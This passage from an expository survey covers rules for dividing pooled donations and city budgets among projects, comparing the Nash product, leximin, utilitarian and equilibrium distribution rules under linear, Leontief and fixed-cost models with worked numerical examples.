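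## How the verdicts change with preferences, outside options and project costs

The case for the Nash product rule assumes that a donor values money she keeps no more than money spent on her least-liked acceptable project. That assumption is realistic for a taxpayer whose alternative is to leave the money with the state, but many donors could send the money to their favourite charity instead. In the earlier example where one donor values only a and another values a at 1 and b at 3, giving her unit to the pool adds 2 to the second donor's utility, but sending it directly to b would add 3.

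### A donor who can fund her favourite alone

Brandl and colleagues also consider a stricter test for such donors. If vᵢ is donor i's value for a unit spent on her favourite project, an extra ε from her must raise her utility by at least ε·vᵢ:

uᵢ(f(C₋ᵢ, Cᵢ)) − uᵢ(f(C₋ᵢ, Cᵢ − ε)) ≥ ε·vᵢ for every ε between 0 and Cᵢ.

No efficient rule passes this test when there are at least four projects and three donors. In the proof, each of three donors has a favorite project that nobody else likes, and all three like a compromise project, x, about half as much as their favorite.

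| Donor | Contribution | a | b | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1 |

An efficient rule can't fund two pet projects at once. If a and b both had money, the rule could move a small amount κ from each to x. Donors 1 and 2 would each lose 1.8κ and gain 2κ, and donor 3 would gain 2κ. So at least two pet projects get nothing when all three donors give. Let c be one of them.

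Suppose donor 3 stays out. By the same argument, at least one of a and b gets nothing. Assume it is b (if it is a, the same reasoning applies with donors 1 and 2 swapped). Donor 2 could have got 1.8 by spending her unit on b, so the test requires the rule to give her at least 1.8. Since b gets nothing, all of this must come from x, so x receives at least 1.8 units.

Donor 3 benefits from that money without paying anything, so her utility is already at least 1.8. If she gives her unit, the test requires her utility to rise by another 1.8, to at least 3.6. Because c gets nothing, x would have to receive 3.6 units, but the pool contains only 3. The proof works for any pet project value between 1.5 and 2.

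With these preferences, the Nash product rule spends all 3 units on x, so every donor has utility 3. If donor 3 leaves and funds c herself, the other two still fund x, and her utility rises to 3.8, with 2 from x and 1.8 from c. If donor 2 then left as well, donor 1's unit would go to a, and donor 2's utility would be 1.8 instead of 2. Donor 2 therefore does better to stay, but she would do better still by moving a tenth of her unit to b, which would raise her utility from 2 to 2.08.

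An employer's matching programme can remove this temptation. If the employer doubles every gift to the pool but not money spent elsewhere, each of the three donors has utility 6 when everyone gives. A donor who leaves gets 4 from the others' doubled gifts and 1.8 from her pet project, or 5.8 in total.

When donations aren't matched, the stricter test is usually the right one for charities, because anyone can donate to them directly. It is less relevant to residents of an apartment block, who may only be able to pay for their favourite improvement through the common fund. The Nash product rule's guarantee is therefore weaker for independent charitable donors than for taxpayers or neighbours.

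The Nash product rule may meet a standard between the two tests. Based on computer experiments, Brandl and colleagues conjecture that extra money is worth at least as much to a donor under this rule as it would be if she divided it among projects in proportion to the utility she already gets from each. The donor who values a at 1 and b at 3 gets half her utility from each project when she gives 1 unit, so if the conjecture holds, she should gain at least 2 per extra unit. She gains 3, because all the extra money goes to b.

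### Allowing each gift to fund only favourites

A stricter version of decomposability requires that each donor's money go only to the projects she values most. No efficient rule satisfies this when there are at least three projects and two donors.

The earlier example proves this. It has two pet projects, a and b, each worth 1.2 to its backer, and a compromise x worth 1 to both donors. The stricter requirement forces the rule to fund a and b, although both donors would be better off if it spent everything on x.

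The table lists donor 1's utility and then donor 2's if each decides for herself where to send her unit.

| | Donor 2 funds x | Donor 2 funds b |
|---|---|---|
| Donor 1 funds x | 2, 2 | 1, 2.2 |
| Donor 1 funds a | 2.2, 1 | 1.2, 1.2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each donor gains 0.2 by switching to her pet project, whatever the other donor does, but both lose if both switch. An office that has already collected the money can spend it all on x. If a website only recommends payments, however, both donors may ignore the recommendation, even though it is decomposable in the ordinary sense.

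With approval preferences, all the projects on a donor's list are equally good, so her least-liked acceptable project is also a favourite. Both stricter tests are then the same as the ordinary ones. The Nash product rule and the conditional utilitarian rule both pass them, but only the Nash product rule is always efficient. As with truthful reporting, these guarantees hold only if donors really are indifferent among the projects they approve.

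### When nobody owns the money

Brandl and colleagues regard ownership of the money as the main difference between their model and earlier work on dividing budgets. If a city provides the money, a resident can't keep her share for herself, so a rule's failure to encourage contributions is no longer a drawback.

Suppose the five donors are instead residents dividing 5 units of city money. The utilitarian rule still gives everything to W, but residents 3 and 4 gave nothing, so they have no reason to regret voting. They can still object that two fifths of the electorate gets nothing. This may be tolerable in a single vote, but if the same majority wins every year, the same residents always go without. However, the rule is efficient and, with approval preferences, also strategyproof.

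More of the objections to leximin still apply when the budget is fixed. Donors can no longer gain by cutting their gifts to the smallest amount that counts, but the rule still ignores how many residents want a project, and residents can still gain by hiding that they like a project.

The Nash product rule also stands out less when the budget is fixed, because many other efficient rules satisfy strict participation, the weaker condition that applies in this case. A city can choose among these rules based on how strongly it wants to protect minorities.

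Some schemes fall between private donations and a city budget because participants choose who receives the money but can't keep it themselves. Amazon's programme allocated $400 million this way between 2013 and 2023, and Poland lets taxpayers direct 1.5% of their income tax to charity. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) argues that the important question in such schemes is how to divide the money rather than how to persuade people to give. Critics of the Polish scheme complain that large organisations collect most of the money while locally popular charities get almost nothing.

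### Donors who want all their projects funded

Linear utilities may be partly to blame for such lopsided outcomes. They treat projects as perfect substitutes, so a donor who approves of a hospital and a school doesn't mind if the school gets nothing, as long as the hospital gets the money instead. Brandt and colleagues study the opposite case, in which a donor cares only about whichever of her projects has the least money relative to what she thinks it should have. Her utility is

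uᵢ(δ) = min δ(x)/vᵢ(x), taken over the projects x she supports.

Under Leontief preferences, a value of 2 for one project and 1 for another means the donor wants the first to have twice as much money. Extra money for a project that already has enough doesn't help her.

Suppose two donors give 6 units each. The first supports projects a and b equally, and the second supports b and c equally. The Nash product rule divides the 12 units very differently depending on how the donors' utility varies with spending.

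| First donor's utility | a | b | c | Utility of each donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of a and b | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Product of a and b | 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Smaller of a and b | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Utilities are not comparable across rows. When the projects are substitutes, the shared project gets all the money. With Leontief preferences, each donor needs her second project as much as the shared one, so all three projects get the same amount.

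The *equilibrium distribution rule* of Brandt and colleagues divides each donor's contribution so that nobody wants to change her own payments, given what the others pay. A project is critical for a donor if taking money from it would lower her utility. A distribution is in equilibrium exactly when it can be split so that each donor pays only for her critical projects. Brandt and colleagues prove that exactly one such distribution always exists, and that with Leontief preferences it is also the Nash outcome.

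In the main example, one donor gives $900 and supports charities A, B and C equally, while another gives $100 and supports C and D equally. If each splits her gift evenly, C gets $350 and D only $50, although the second donor would rather have given more to D. The equilibrium rule gives A, B and C $300 each and D $100, with the first donor funding A, B and C and the second funding D. If the donors instead saw the charities they support as substitutes, the only efficient distribution would give all $1,000 to C.

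The donors can also reach this outcome by taking turns:

- The second donor starts by giving $50 each to C and D.
- The first donor then brings A, B and C up to about $317 each, which takes $267 for C and $317 for each of the others.
- The second donor moves her $50 from C to D.
- The first donor moves about $17 from each of A and B to C, which leaves A, B and C with $300 each.

To adjust her donation, each donor only needs to see how much the charities have received, not the other donor's preferences. Brandt and colleagues prove that these adjustments always approach the equilibrium, provided no donor has to wait indefinitely for her turn.

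The equilibrium rule can also help small charities. Suppose ten donors give $30 each, and each wants a common-disease charity to get twice as much as a different rare-disease charity that only she supports. If each donor could name only one recipient, the common-disease charity would get all $300. If each split her gift two to one, it would get $200 and each rare-disease charity $10. The equilibrium rule gives the common-disease charity $50 and each rare-disease charity $25, which is the ratio every donor wants. If donors instead had linear utility, valuing each dollar to the common-disease charity at 2 and each dollar to their own rare-disease charity at 1, the Nash product rule would give all the money to the common-disease charity.

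### Why the conflict with truthful reporting disappears

The impossibility theorem for approval preferences relies on donors being willing to accept less money for one project in return for more for another. In the five-donor example, donors 1 to 4 didn't mind moving money from Y to W and from Z to X, so funding both Y and Z was wasteful. If all five instead have Leontief preferences and support the projects on their lists equally, the equilibrium rule spends 1.25 units on each of the four projects. The same shift would now lower the utility of donors 1 to 4, because each would have a project with less funding.

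Donor 1 also no longer gains by hiding W. With approval preferences, this lie raised her utility by 11% under the Nash product rule, because money for Y could make up for money lost from W. With Leontief preferences, money for Y can't make up for that loss, and in this example the lie has no effect because all four projects still get 1.25 units.

Brandt and colleagues prove that no group can gain by misreporting together. Suppose a group lied and at least one member gained while none lost. Every project critical for a member would then have at least as much money as before, and some would have more. The group already spent all its money on these projects when it reported honestly, so an outsider must now be paying more for at least one of them. She pays only for her critical projects, and this one has at least as much money as before, so her utility can't have fallen either.

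She can therefore join the group, and still nobody in it loses. Repeating the argument adds another outsider, and so on until the group includes everyone. Nobody is then left to supply the extra money, so the assumed gain was impossible.

The rule also ensures that a charity never loses money when a donor comes to value it more, though it can under the Nash product rule with approval preferences. Nor does a charity lose money when someone gives more to the pool, so the organisers can pay out gifts as they arrive without reclaiming money later.

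The same theorem shows that donors can't gain by giving less, but it assumes that money they hold back is worth nothing to them. The rule fails the ordinary contribution test in the same example as leximin restricted to decomposable distributions. Three donors support {a}, {b} and {a,b}, and a fourth supports only a. When the fourth donor adds 1 unit to the pool, her utility rises by only half a unit. Project a then has 2 units, but it would have 2.5 if she gave her unit directly to a instead. The rule is therefore safer for programmes like the Polish one, where participants can't withdraw, than for private donations.

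### When the equilibrium rule agrees with leximin

If every donor values the projects on her list equally, the equilibrium rule gives the same distribution as leximin restricted to decomposable distributions. This is true whether leximin is applied to the donors' utilities or to the amounts the projects receive. Without the restriction, the outcomes can differ. In the $900 and $100 example, ordinary leximin would give each charity $250, so $150 of the first donor's money would go to D, which she doesn't support.

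These rules give different results when donors want unequal amounts for their projects. Suppose two donors give 30 units each. The first wants project y to get twice as much as project x (values 2 and 1), and the second wants y and z to get equal amounts (values 1 and 1).

| Rule | x | y | z | Donor 1's utility | Donor 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (Nash product) | 12 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
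| Leximin for donors, decomposable only | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Leximin for projects, decomposable only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Under leximin for donors, the second donor pays 15 units to y. Project y already gets more than she needs, so she would rather send some of that money to z. In equilibrium, she pays 6 units to y and 24 to z.

### Between substitutes and complements

Most donors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Someone who donates to a food bank and a school may be unhappy if the school gets nothing, but still glad when the food bank gets more. One way to model this is to multiply the amounts spent on the projects she supports, as in the second row of the table with a, b and c. Economists call such utilities Cobb-Douglas.

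The good results no longer hold after this change. The equilibrium is still 4 units for each project, which gives each donor a utility of 4 × 4 = 16. But the distribution 3, 6, 3 would give each donor 18, so the equilibrium is inefficient. The first donor can also gain by lying under the equilibrium rule. If she claims to support only a, the rule spends 6 units on a and 3 on each of the others, which raises her true utility from 16 to 18.

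The Nash product rule is more robust, since the limit of 2 that Aziz and colleagues proved for gains from lying holds for all concave utilities. In the special case of Leontief preferences, no one can gain by lying.

How people judge divisions matters for public budgets too. In *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024) let each person name an ideal division and compare ways of measuring how far the actual one falls short. One common measure adds up the differences between each project's ideal and actual shares. Suppose a resident wants to give two large districts 40% each and two small ones 10% each. By this measure, a division of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% is as good as one of 40%, 40%, 20% and 0%, even though the second gives one small district nothing. With Leontief preferences, the first scores 0.75 and the second scores 0.

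Whether a rule can be efficient, strategyproof and proportional depends on this choice. If people add up the differences, no rule can be all three when there are more than two projects. Proportional here means only that when each voter wants the whole budget spent on a single project, each project's share of the budget equals its share of the voters. With Leontief preferences, the Nash product rule is all three. It is also the only rule that no group can manipulate and that gives no group a reason to take its share of the budget and spend it separately.

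### Projects that need their full price

So far every project could use any amount of money, but some projects, such as wells, have a fixed cost. *Participatory Funding Coordination* (Aziz and Ganguly, 2021) studies such projects, which donors either fund in full or not at all. Each donor has a budget and a list of approved projects, and her utility is the total cost of the funded projects on her list. The rule may leave part of her budget unspent.

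Several requirements that are easy to meet with divisible projects now have to be stated separately:

- *Minimal return*: a donor's utility is at least what she pays.
- *Implementability*: each donor's payments go only to projects she approves, as in decomposability.
- *Individual rationality*: a donor gets at least as much as she could by using her whole budget alone.
- *Core stability*: no group could pool its budgets and make every member better off.

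Individual rationality requires that each donor do at least as well in the pool as with the outside option of funding projects alone. If every project costs more than any donor's budget, this option is worthless, so every outcome meets the requirement. Fixed costs can therefore make it easier to keep donors in the pool.

They also create a conflict between efficiency and spending each donor's money only on projects she approves. In an example from Aziz and Ganguly, five donors have 14 units in total.

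| Donor | Budget | A (cost 7) | B (cost 4) | C (cost 3) | D (cost 7) | E (cost 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The donors can pay for A, B and C without anyone funding a project she doesn't approve. Their utilities are then 4, 7, 7, 7 and 3. Funding D and E instead would also cost 14 and would give everyone utility 7, so donors 1 and 5 would gain and nobody would lose. But E's supporters have only 6 units, one less than E costs, so donor 4 or 5 would have to pay the remaining unit, and neither approves E.

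The Nash product rule always avoids this conflict when projects are divisible, but not when they have fixed costs. Suppose two donors with 20 units each approve only X, which costs 30, and a third with 5 units approves only Y, which costs 10. The Nash product rule funds both projects, because that is the only way to give every donor some utility. The third donor can pay only half the cost of Y, so the other two have to pay the rest.

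### Why even the utilitarian rule rewards lying

The utilitarian rule is strategyproof when donors have approval preferences and projects are divisible. Aziz and Ganguly show that when projects have fixed costs, the rule is not strategyproof with three donors and three projects.

| Donor | Budget | X (cost 10) | Y (cost 4) | Z (cost 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
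| 3 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The donors have 19 units, enough for any two projects but not all three. Funding Y and Z gives a total utility of 39, X and Z gives 37, and X and Y gives 22. If everyone is honest, the rule funds Y and Z, and donor 3 has utility 13. If she hides her approval of Y, the reported total for Y and Z falls to 35, so the rule funds X and Z instead and her true utility rises to 19.

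If the projects were divisible, the rule would spend all 19 units on Y and Z, which everyone approves, and donor 3 would already have the highest possible utility. With fixed costs, Y and Z together use only 13 units. By hiding her approval of a small project, she makes room for a larger one and puts the remaining 6 units to use. The same lie works under the Nash product rule, and Aziz and Ganguly found a similar one for leximin. Requiring minimal return or implementability doesn't prevent these lies.

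The rules also become hard to compute. Even with a single donor, finding the most valuable set of projects within her budget is a version of the subset sum problem, for which no fast general method is known. Checking whether donors can pay for a given set without funding projects they dislike is much easier.

Aziz and Ganguly ran simulations to see how much welfare the two payment requirements cost. They used two kinds of group.

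| | Shared house | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3–6 | 20–50 |
| Projects | 5–12 | 3–8 |
| Budget per person | 300–600 | 0–400 |
| Cost per project | 50–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |

The house budgets reflect one or two weeks' rent in Australia, and the projects are things like furniture and appliances. On average, minimal return substantially reduced both total utility and the utility of the worst-off person. Implementability added only a little to this loss. Both requirements reduced utility less in the crowdfunding groups, where many people could contribute to each expensive project. The Nash product rule came between the other two, with more total utility than leximin and higher utility for the worst-off person than the utilitarian rule.

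### Adding private donations to public money

Later work allows money to have value outside the pool. *Coordinating Monetary Contributions in Participatory Budgeting* (Aziz, Gujar and colleagues, 2022) defines a person's utility as the value of the funded projects minus what she pays. In this model, a computer can get as close as desired to the highest total welfare in a reasonable time, but even a very weak participation requirement makes a good approximation computationally hard. The difficulty disappears in some special cases, such as when each person wants one particular set of projects and, for any two people, either one set contains the other or the sets share no projects.

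Donations can also supplement a city's budget. *Participatory Budgeting with Donations and Diversity Constraints* (Chen, Lackner and Maly, 2022) studies a model in which residents pledge money to particular projects, which reduces the public cost of those projects. Wealthy residents could then buy influence over how the city spends its own money. Suppose the city has 100 units and must choose between a park and a car park that cost 100 each, and most residents prefer the park. If one resident pledges 90 units to the car park, a rule that compares votes per unit of public money may choose the car park, leaving the city with 90 units, which is not enough to build the park.

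To prevent this, Chen and colleagues look for rules under which no voter is worse off than if the city had ignored all donations. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey, notes that they found several such rules. These rules protect residents who can't afford to donate, but they don't guarantee that donors will benefit by at least as much as they give.

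*Participatory Budgeting with Donations* (2025) extends this line of work to ballots where voters divide points among projects and can add their own money to increase their satisfaction. City budgets and blockchain communities motivated the model. Donors provide only part of the money, so a rule has to respect a donor's claim to her own gift without giving her more say over the public money.
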